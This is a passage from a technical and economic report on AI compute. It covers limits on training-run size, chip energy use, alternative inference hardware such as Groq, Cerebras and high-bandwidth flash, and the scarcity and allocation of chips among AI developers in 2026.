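A model adjusts its weights after each batch of text, which must pass forward and back through every layer. In a model with 100 layers of two matrix multiplications each, that takes 400 multiplications in sequence. If each takes 9 microseconds, including a 4.5-microsecond delay measured on an A100 and time for communication, an adjustment takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips the developer has. A three-month training run then has time for about 2.2 billion adjustments, or 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens at 4 million tokens per batch. By a common rule of thumb, a dense model should have one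 weight for every 20 training tokens, so this model would have 440 trillion weights and take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

Training becomes inefficient long before this. By one calculation, once a run on H100s exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, data cannot move fast enough and each chip falls below 80% of the speed it could sustain alone. For the older A100, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The H100 reaches its limit slightly sooner because its arithmetic speed improved more than its connections did. Beyond that point, doubling the number of chips raises the speed by only 60% to 70%.

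The table shows how far different improvements would move the point where efficiency falls, for dense models on H100s.

| Change | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Nvidia's fastest links between all chips, not just groups of 8 | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both of these | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batches that grow much faster with the size of the run | 3 × 10³³ |

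The last row matters most and is the least certain. A larger batch lets more chips work at the same time, but beyond some size, extra text hardly improves the adjustment. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed this size grows slowly with the size of the run. Researchers at DeepSeek had reported much faster growth, and the last row uses DeepSeek's result. The calculation also ignores broken chips and assumes that models keep roughly their present design. Its result depends on the square of several uncertain numbers.

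A November 2024 forecast expected the largest training runs to reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years. Nvidia's move from 8 linked chips to 72 has since raised the limit on the size of a run. Money may run out before that limit is reached, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### Energy and heat

An H100 at full speed uses about 0.35 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 8-bit operation. Ma and Patterson list an HBM4 memory stack that reads 1,638 gigabytes a second at 40 watts, which works out to about 24 picojoules per byte. Reading one byte therefore takes about as much energy as 70 operations. A chip serving a single user performs only two operations per byte it reads, so nearly all the energy goes into reading. With enough users to keep an H100's arithmetic circuits busy, reading would take only about a tenth of the energy.

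Patel and Singh give a much wider gap, in which reading 64 bits from memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and an operation takes only a few. Their figures are for older chips and memory outside the package. Reading 64 bits from HBM4 takes about 200 picojoules, largely because the memory is next to the processor. The energy to send a bit depends mostly on the length of the wire, so smaller transistors help little. The next large reduction would have to come from moving memory even closer.

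All of this electricity turns into heat. Tom's Hardware puts the total draw from the grid at 2.55 kilowatts per GB300, or about 184 kilowatts for a machine with 72 of them. Packing parts closer together shortens the wires but leaves less surface for cooling. For stacked designs, Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor more slowly, which slows decode only slightly because the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle during decode anyway. Heat therefore limits how tightly designers can pack fast arithmetic circuits more than it limits total computing, which a company can spread over more buildings.

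### A slowdown, and demand that outruns it

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives growth rates for demand as of November 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* repeats the 40% figure for energy efficiency.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of AI hardware | 1.4× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× |

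If the computing power of the chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.49-fold, buyers have to spend about 1.7 times as much each year and need about 1.8 times as much electricity for the new chips. Spending has risen faster in training, where Epoch AI finds that the cost of leading runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. Well under half of the growth in computing power has come from better chips, and the rest from higher spending.

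For running agents, hardware has done better than these rates suggest. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here, partly because Vera Rubin is a smaller improvement than Blackwell was.

The evidence suggests that GPUs and TPUs will keep improving, but more slowly. Performance per dollar was rising as fast in 2025 as over the previous decade, the newest memory is much faster than the previous generation, and silicon is still far from its physical limits. However, number formats cannot get much shorter, and memory, the largest cost, has been getting more expensive per gigabyte. Epoch AI's data stop at the end of 2025, before memory prices surged, so the figures for 2026 may already be worse.

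Computing capacity could keep growing if chips improved more slowly, but the growth would cost more. If performance per dollar rose by 20% a year instead of 49%, buyers who still wanted 2.5 times as much computing each year would have to slightly more than double their spending annually. After three years they would be spending about nine times as much as today, compared with just under five times at the present rate of improvement.

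## Could other chip designs make inference cheaper?

Several other designs could make inference cheaper, especially for fast answers and long agent sessions, but the ones already on sale mostly work alongside GPUs. Most of these designs are built around the fact that decode spends its time reading memory, and their designers have to choose between fast memory and large memory. The table shows this tradeoff for four kinds of memory, with figures from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Cerebras (2026) and Ma and Patterson.

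| Memory | Capacity | Read speed | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 3 microseconds |
| One Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 2 microseconds |
| One stack of HBM4 | 48 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 29 milliseconds |
| One stack of high-bandwidth flash | 512 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 313 milliseconds |

### Keeping the model on the chip

Groq and Cerebras, two American companies about a decade old, store the weights in SRAM, the fast memory that chipmakers build into the processor itself. This removes the slow trip to separate memory, but SRAM takes up so much silicon that a chip can hold very little of it. Groq's earlier chips had 230 megabytes each, according to Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026). The 70-billion-parameter example model fills 70 gigabytes, so it would need

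70 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 304 chips

before there was any room for a KV cache. The same model just fits on one H100. It needs 140 of the newer Groq 3 chips, or two of Cerebras's, each of which is an entire silicon wafer.

In return, a Groq 3 chip needs only four users to keep it busy, compared with about 295 for an H100, according to Erdil's formula for the critical batch size. In theory, an operator can therefore sell fast tokens without leaving most of the arithmetic circuits idle.

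Artificial Analysis measured a rack of 256 Groq 3 chips at 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, with 100,000 tokens of context. The next-fastest public service reached 870. The comparison favors Groq because the rack handled one request at a time on a private connection, while the other services were shared with other customers. The model was also small enough to fit in one rack. Each token took about 290 microseconds, although all 256 chips together could read the weights in less than one microsecond. Layers have to run one after another, so chips spend much of their time waiting, which makes total bandwidth a poor predictor of the rack's speed.

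Cerebras runs a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by giving each wafer a few layers and passing results from one wafer to the next. OpenAI says the model runs up to 14 times as fast this way as on its standard service. Whole tasks speed up less, because an agent also waits for its tools. In Cerebras's own tests, office tasks were completed 5.6 times as fast and questions from Humanity's Last Exam 6.9 times as fast.

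Evidence on cost is much weaker and comes from the sellers. Nvidia, which now makes Groq's chips, claims that combining Groq racks with its newest GPUs produces 35 times more output per megawatt than Blackwell for trillion-parameter models. Nvidia's target price is $45 per million tokens, about what OpenAI charges for standard output from its best models. OpenAI's Ultrafast service, which began on Cerebras hardware, cost $300 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra at launch, according to IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元：OpenAI 推出 GPT‑6 Astra Ultrafast 服务* (2026). That was six times the standard price of $50 listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for up to six times the speed.

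Ma and Patterson conclude that on-chip memory alone is not enough, because language models soon outgrew it and both companies had to add external memory. The KV cache makes the shortage worse. A Groq 3 rack holds 128 gigabytes. After loading the example model's weights, 58 gigabytes remain for the cache, enough for three conversations of 100,000 tokens. The weights of a two-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits would alone fill almost 16 racks.

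### Separate chips for prefill and decode

The makers' answer has been to share the work with GPUs, which have the memory that on-chip designs lack. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire most of its engineers. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 it showed three ways to combine the two kinds of chip:

- The GPUs process the prompt, and the Groq chips write the answer.
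- The GPUs keep the KV cache and relate each token to earlier ones. The Groq chips run the feed-forward part of each layer, which holds most of the weights and needs no cache.
- A small model on the Groq chips drafts tokens, and the large model on the GPUs checks them.

By Nvidia's own measurements, these arrangements ran a two-trillion-parameter model with 400,000 tokens of cached context at three to five times the performance of its Rubin GPUs alone.

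Cerebras now uses AMD's GPUs for prefill. It expects the combination to produce up to five times as many tokens per megawatt, according to Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (2026). Anthony (2026) reported in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* that SambaNova, another maker of decode chips, showed a similar system in November with Intel GPUs that have no HBM.

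Leaving out HBM could be the larger saving, since HBM makes up most of an accelerator's component cost. An H100 at half its peak speed needs 0.28 seconds to process a 2,000-token prompt with the example model. To keep up, memory has to deliver the 70 gigabytes of weights once in that time, which is 250 gigabytes a second, about a thirteenth of what the H100's memory provides. By Ma and Patterson's figures, five ordinary low-power memory modules would supply that bandwidth and hold 80 gigabytes, using about 15 watts. (The sum ignores the traffic from intermediate results.)

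The operator gives up flexibility, because a fixed mix of chips suits a particular balance of work. If customers start sending longer prompts and asking for shorter answers, the decode chips sit idle while prompts queue.

Customers are buying these systems anyway. *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that Groq 3 racks entered full production in August and that the cloud company Nebius is due to switch on its first ones before the end of the year. OpenAI has a $20 billion agreement with Cerebras, and Microsoft and Oracle have signed up too. But CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026) reports that Cerebras lacked the capacity for a broad launch of Ultrafast.

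### High-bandwidth flash

Flash is the memory in phones and solid-state drives. High-bandwidth flash (HBF) stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks ordinary memory chips, with the goal of increasing capacity. SanDisk proposed it, and the memory maker SK Hynix later joined in developing it. One stack would hold about ten times as much data as a stack of HBM4, and the data could be read at the same speed.

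The weights of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, take up about a terabyte, which would fill 21 stacks of HBM4 or two of HBF. The two HBF stacks have only a tenth of the bandwidth of the 21 HBM4 stacks, so they would need about 0.3 seconds to read every weight once. HBF therefore suits mixture-of-experts models with few users, which read a small share of their weights for each token, better than it suits large dense models.

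Flash has other drawbacks. A read takes microseconds to start and fetches at least 4,096 bytes, compared with well under a microsecond and 32 bytes for HBM. A stack can draw twice the power. Above all, rewriting wears flash out. Ma and Patterson would use it for weights and for text that rarely changes, such as a company's code or an index of the web, but rule it out for a KV cache that changes with every token.

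Reading flash also causes problems because each read slightly disturbs neighbouring cells, so the controller has to copy a block to a fresh place after roughly 100,000 to a million reads (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026, *FLINT*). A stack running at full speed would reach that limit every half-minute to five minutes, and each copy takes about 55 milliseconds. The paper, written mostly by Huawei researchers, proposes adding a spare section to every flash chip so that one section at a time can go offline to receive fresh copies while the others keep serving the model. The proposed controller also requests the next batch of weights before the current one has finished arriving, which hides the delay at the start of each read.

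In simulations of six large models, this design produced 2.2 times the output of GPUs with HBM alone. The HBM-only system needed 3.1 times as many GPU packages to deliver a token every 50 milliseconds. The controller matters a great deal. The new design was 6.2 times as fast as an earlier proposal for combining HBM and HBF, which implies that the earlier one would have been slower than HBM alone.

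*Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving* (Yu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests the use of flash that Ma and Patterson rule out. The simulated system keeps recent parts of the KV cache in HBM and moves older parts to flash, so that an agent's context is still available when it returns from a tool call. The researchers replayed recorded agent sessions, and a version of them five times as long, with the model GLM-5.2 on 16 Nvidia B200 GPUs.

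| Memory stacks per GPU | Original sessions | Longer sessions | Time per token, longer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 HBM | 2.2 hours | 42 hours | 151 ms |
| 8 HBM and 8 HBF | 1.0 hour | 5.5 hours | 217 ms |
| 4 HBM and 4 HBF | 1.2 hours | 7.6 hours | 337 ms |

The gains come mainly from avoiding repeated work. Without flash, the GPUs kept discarding old contexts and then had to reload or recompute them. With flash, each user waited longer for a token, but the whole job finished far sooner. A smaller dense model on one GPU gained much less. Adding flash cut its time by 21% but raised its energy use by 16%, and replacing half the HBM with flash made it 6% slower.

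The flash's lifespan depended on how the system scheduled requests. When it admitted them in order of arrival, the flash lasted an estimated one year. When it favoured requests whose context was already in memory and kept a tenth of the space free, the estimate rose to 13.6 years. That figure assumes each cell can be rewritten 100,000 times, because manufacturers have published little about how HBF handles writing. The simulator's results were within 4% of real runs on H100s, but that comparison did not include flash. Both studies model a memory that is still in development.

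### Computing in or beside the memory

Another way to avoid moving data is to do the arithmetic in or near the memory. Processing-in-memory puts small processors on the memory chip, while processing-near-memory puts them on a separate chip close by. Ma and Patterson estimate that the first gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt and the second 2 to 5 times.

They still prefer putting processors beside the memory rather than inside the memory chips, mostly because of software. A processor inside a memory chip can access only its own bank of 32 to 64 megabytes, so a programmer would have to cut the example model into between 1,100 and 2,200 pieces that rarely need to exchange data. With processors beside the memory, three to five pieces are enough. Processors made in memory factories are also slow and use a lot of power, and they take up room that would otherwise store data.

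Patel and Singh seem to disagree, since they call processing-in-memory the most promising near-term answer to the memory problem. The difference is partly one of vocabulary, because they survey both kinds together, and they too expect it to complement other chips. Working hardware has existed for several years. Samsung presented HBM with built-in processors in 2021, and SK Hynix presented a comparable graphics memory in 2022. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, write from experience that processing-in-memory is too hard to use for language models in data centres. They think it has better prospects in phones, which run small models for one person.

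Stacking memory directly on the processor is a form of near-memory computing. The connections run vertically through the whole surface instead of across the processor's crowded edge. In the simpler version, designers add processors to the base chip that every HBM stack already has. Bandwidth stays the same, but the shorter path uses a third to a half of the power. A custom stack could also raise bandwidth, but it would be harder to cool and would tie the processor to one supplier's memory unless the industry agrees on a standard. Ma and Patterson's examples of stacking are research proposals and a concept that AMD presented in 2023.

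### Faster messages between chips

Low-delay networks attack the time that chips spend waiting for each other's results. Groq's chips pass a message in 350 nanoseconds, about a third of the microsecond in Erdil's model of how chips share the work. With the shorter delay, the model's formula for the 70-billion-parameter example becomes

0.22 × (√N − 1) + 20.9 ÷ N

milliseconds per token on N H100s. The shortest possible time falls from 3.2 milliseconds with 16 chips to 1.7 with about 33. An operator content with the old speed could reach it with 8 chips instead of 16, at half the cost per token.

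Nvidia already sells switches that add up partial results as they pass through the network, which saves a round of messages. Ma and Patterson also suggest a more radical approach, using an earlier result instead of waiting for a late message, if the answers stay good enough. Reducing delays usually means the network can carry less data.

Optical links would do little to reduce delay within a rack. They are more useful for fast connections over longer distances, which can link more chips than one rack can hold.

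### Light, analog circuits and fixed models

Some researchers want to replace digital arithmetic. Photonic chips calculate with light, and neuromorphic chips imitate the signals of nerve cells, in some cases with analog circuits. Patel and Singh conclude that both are promising but not ready for production at the scale of the leading models. Both still require storing a terabyte of weights and moving them to where the calculation happens.

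A chip with one model's weights built into its circuits would not have to read them from memory, though it would still have to read a KV cache for each user. Its weakness is that the model would become outdated. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given score on science questions falls about fivefold a year. If that continues, a fixed chip that starts out ten times cheaper than its rivals would lose that advantage in about 17 months. It would suit a small model used for a stable task, such as transcribing speech, better than a leading model.

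### Designs that outlast their models

Designing a chip takes years, so its designers have to guess what models will look like when it is finished. Groq described its architecture in 2020, when the typical workload was image recognition, and language models then outgrew the chip's memory. The problem persists in the current generation. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 already stores most of its weights in 4 bits, but Groq 3 lacks Nvidia's 4-bit number format, which a later version will add. This is a serious drawback because the chip is short of memory.

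Models change much faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within four months of previewing GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras's wafers. Most such changes don't cause problems for chip designers, but a change in how models work might. If language models came to write many tokens at once and then refine them, as image generators do, arithmetic would become the bottleneck again. Ma and Patterson note that this could greatly simplify inference hardware, but it would also leave owners of specialised decode chips with hardware designed for a different bottleneck.

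Software adds to the risk. Groq's compiler schedules every step of a calculation in advance, down to the clock cycle, so a new kind of model needs new compiler work before it runs well. Programmers who do that work for a new chip cannot be sure its maker won't drop it. Nvidia announced a prefill chip without HBM, the Rubin CPX, in September 2025 and dropped it within a year to concentrate on Groq, after some customers had already tuned software for it. GPUs run almost any model from the first day, which helps explain why they still bring in about 80% of accelerator revenue, according to an estimate that Patel and Singh cite.

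### What could change costs before 2030

Pairing GPUs with specialised decode chips has the best chance of making inference cheaper, because factories are already making both. It should lower the cost of fast service first, but it will do less for cheap bulk work, where hundreds of users already share each reading of the weights. Volumes of decode chips are also small so far. Cerebras expects about $950 million of revenue in 2026, whereas Nvidia forecast $1 trillion from its Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems through 2027. Cerebras has contracted 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026). The effect on average prices is therefore unlikely to be large before 2028.

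HBF could have a larger effect on long agent sessions and very large models, where the simulated savings are greatest. For that to happen before 2030, memory makers would have to deliver it in volume by about 2028, at a price per gigabyte well below HBM's and with a lifespan close to the one in the simulations. Processors in the base of HBM stacks are also plausible before 2030 because they build on an existing part, but they would do more to save electricity than to speed up decode. Custom stacks need new standards and cooling, and photonic and neuromorphic chips need more development, so all three are more likely to matter in the 2030s.

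## How scarce is AI compute, and who gets it?

In 2026 AI compute was so scarce that even Google and Meta could not get all they wanted, and suppliers favoured customers who could commit to years of payments. OpenAI and Anthropic expanded faster than the industry as a whole, although they own very few chips.

### Who uses the chips and who owns them

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the five American developers with the largest supplies were using for research, training and inference in December 2025. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX.

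| Developer | Estimate (million H100e) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and other cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | SpaceX |

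The width of each range depends mostly on what the company has disclosed. OpenAI has published the power capacity of its data centres, and most of SpaceXAI's chips are in two well-studied sites in Memphis. Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories, outside customers, and the systems that choose adverts and posts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses such evidence in a simulation and acknowledges some guesswork. OpenAI almost certainly had more compute than Anthropic, but it is unclear whether it had more than DeepMind.

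The amount of compute a company owns can differ greatly from the amount its AI lab uses. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and Meta owned about 2.3 million, more than OpenAI rented. But about half of Google's AI chips serve its cloud business, and others run services such as recommendations, so DeepMind used only about a third of what Google owned. Anthropic, by contrast, relies heavily on leasing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

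Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million were running, which would give the five developers 38% of running capacity. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the five had about half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics. These estimates leave out the chips cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Including them might add a quarter to each developer's total.

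### The position in late 2026

Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in spending on compute. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI still spends more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, while Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first three quarters.

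New York Times reporters Muppidi and Huang put Anthropic's expected capacity for 2026 at more than 3.5 gigawatts, which the company aims to double in 2027. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If it gets as much computing per gigawatt as it did then, 3.5 gigawatts amounts to about 3 million H100e, though newer chips should raise that somewhat.

Anthropic's updated prospectus, which it filed before selling shares to the public, shows $895.4 billion of commitments for computing and chips through 2045. The total equals more than 22 years of spending at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, and Anthropic cannot back out of most of the commitments. The table shows, by supplier, the largest commitments that Muppidi and Huang list. Fluidstack and Lambda are "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips or data centres.

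| Supplier | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion |
| SpaceX | $120.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion |

Anthropic's contract with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). A week before Anthropic announced the contract, OpenAI wrote to investors that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic.

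### Prices, queues and refusals

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in the year to October 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Early in the AI boom, a company could rent a cluster of chips from a large cloud provider without a multi-year commitment. Providers now want multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% paid upfront, and they sometimes ask a start-up to find a guarantor.

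Small customers have had trouble finding even small amounts of compute. One start-up needed 120 GPUs for two months and could not get a suitable contract, so its backer, Y Combinator, set up a cluster for the companies it invests in. SF Compute, which vets data centres and rents out their capacity, found that one promising set of servers was in what looked like a converted chicken coop.

The large developers rationed their computing power. In March 2026 Anthropic began limiting access to its tools at busy times, and in April its service was down for about 30 minutes a day, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, to free computing power for other work. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, stopped accepting new subscribers for its coding assistant.

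Money could not always buy enough compute. *Sold Out*, from the newsletter aicentral (2026), reports that Google told Meta in March it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy. Meta had been using Gemini to moderate content and detect scams. The shortfall disrupted several internal projects, and Meta told its staff to use fewer tokens. Meta was not short of money, since it planned to invest at least $115 billion that year.

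The shortage was probably not yet general. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025. These chips made up about 40% of all AI compute. The estimate assumes they all ran the trillion-weight model Kimi K2.6 and gave each user at least 35 tokens a second.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
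|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI estimated demand by extrapolating from the token use of engineers at Apple and staff at Meta to every software engineer who uses AI daily. The estimate was 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. Chips could easily meet this demand if requests were short, but perhaps not if they were long agent sessions. The comparison is rough because outsiders do not know how large the leading closed models are, and developers also need chips for research.

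Demand seems to be growing about 10-fold a year and the capacity to serve it 3.4-fold. At those rates, a fivefold surplus would disappear in 18 months. Epoch AI expects people who will pay for the best models to face higher prices, while everyday users move to smaller models.

### Renting from rivals

The shortage has pushed competitors to do business with each other. In late March 2026, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown visited xAI's offices to negotiate for some of Musk's computing power. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports. A year at that rate costs about twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Anthropic got all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2. SpaceX was training its next model,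 Grok 5, at Colossus 2 at the time, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

Later agreements raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion. Payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes these terms from the prospectus. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay about $37 billion a year, almost as much as its total annual compute spending at its third-quarter pace.

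Either side could end the original agreements with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from the updated prospectus that either side could first give notice in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for the other. SpaceX could have all its chips back by the end of May, before much of Anthropic's longer-term capacity arrives. Anthropic could also leave if it found something cheaper. Short-term capacity costs more, and the updated prospectus puts it at $5.0 billion for a single quarter.

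Google rents from SpaceX too, although it owns more AI chips than anyone else. It pays $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs to serve Gemini's business customers until its own capacity catches up with demand. This is about $11.50 per GPU per hour, compared with close to $3 for an H100 in August, so Google is getting newer chips, paying a large premium for quick delivery, or both. Google has also promised a great deal of its own capacity to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini.

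Some of Anthropic's rivals refused to give it computing capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, to ask for some. Meta debated whether to give Anthropic any chips and decided against it for now.

Google's own researchers also compete for chips, both with one another and with cloud customers, who pay immediately. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the best-known AI researchers, who had left to start a company. Less than two years later Shazeer told a team that it had lost compute to another Google project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. People familiar with the matter say that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal allocation process to move chips to projects he considers important. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term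 research.

### What limits the supply

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes accelerator processors on silicon wafers, then packages each one with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron in a process called CoWoS. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. If installation takes another quarter, chips from a wafer started today would produce their first tokens in about seven months.

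The tightest point in this chain has moved about once a year.

| Period | Tightest input | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Packaging | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity |
| Second half of 2025 | HBM | The same four companies bought nearly all the HBM, while their share of packaging fell to 80–85% |
| Late 2026 | Leading-edge wafers, with HBM still short | TSMC and Samsung had no spare capacity on important production lines |

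The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory became scarce as designers moved to chips that need much more of it, such as Nvidia's B300, which has twice as much as the H200. The shortage occurred even though US export controls had just shut Chinese buyers out of the market.

Wafers were less of a limit in 2025, because the four designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced ones. Phones, PCs and network equipment used most of the rest, so an AI company could get more by outbidding their makers. That became harder in 2026. By July, customers had reserved all of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity for the rest of the year, and the newest accelerators, including Nvidia's Rubin, use that process. Samsung had no free capacity on its 4-nanometre lines until 2028 and set quotas on some of its processes. In December, Broadcom, which makes Google's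 TPUs with TSMC, still needed more wafers, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*. It was also short of optical components and printed circuit boards, and shortages of these can delay finished machines even when there are enough chips.

HBM is still scarce. All three makers said in the spring that they had sold most of their 2026 output, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply until 2030, according to Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC veut augmenter ses tarifs* (2026). As a seller, SK Hynix benefits when customers believe this, but some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, which suggests they do believe it.

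Packaging is in shorter supply again too. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that TSMC waits as long as eight months for new equipment, up from three to six. Testing has also slowed production. A Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as one from the H100's generation, and a Rubin chip could take seven times as long. Still, the packaging shortage should ease sooner than the wafer shortage. Goldman Sachs expects TSMC's packaging capacity to grow 114% in 2027, whereas a new chip factory takes two to three years to build.

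Chipmakers have been slow to build because they fear being left with idle factories. According to the Hindustan Times article on the bottleneck, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned more than $750 billion of capital spending for 2026, triple what they spent in 2024. About 50 of the largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment planned less than a third of that amount, up by only half since 2024. TSMC invested about half of its sales in 2022 and about a third in 2026. It has since raised its 2026 spending plan from about $55 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

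### Power and opposition to data centres

Chips also need buildings with electricity. In the spring of 2026, Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis said there were too few chips to fill the data centres then under construction, so chips were the tighter limit. But by June, builders had started work on only half of the American data centres due to open that year, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026). TSMC has been sending specialists to the United States to check construction progress and power supplies before it commits to more factories.

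Local opposition adds to the delays. By one count, residents and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 to ban new data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, but lawmakers in more than ten other states were considering similar measures. Many people worry that data centres will raise their electricity bills.

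Sites that already have a power connection have become valuable. Former cryptocurrency miners own many of them, and Anthropic has signed contracts with several such companies. It has also explored converting old coal plants and factories. Brown, who is in charge of compute at Anthropic, said in September that the industry had "a huge shortage of the power and labour" it needed. This is compatible with Chiam's account, because chips can be the tighter limit for the industry as a whole while a developer that has ordered a million of them still lacks the power to run them.

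### How long the leaders can outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow so quickly partly because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI put their combined share at 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. Suppose they have 20% and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock triples. After t years their share is

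20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

This gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. They would reach 100% after about five and a half years, but their growth would have to slow before then because other users will not give up every chip. If all five leading developers grew this fast from a combined 45%, they would reach 100% within three years.

After that, developers can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. Annual investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. To keep quadrupling compute while a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, the industry would have to multiply its investment by

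4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7

every year. From $1 trillion in 2027, investment would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, or around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth.

The fourfold annual growth that has driven much of the progress so far would end at that point, but Epoch AI does not predict that progress itself would stop. If investment stayed at $1 trillion a year, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and new chips would keep getting better. Developers could also continue research with a fixed amount of compute.

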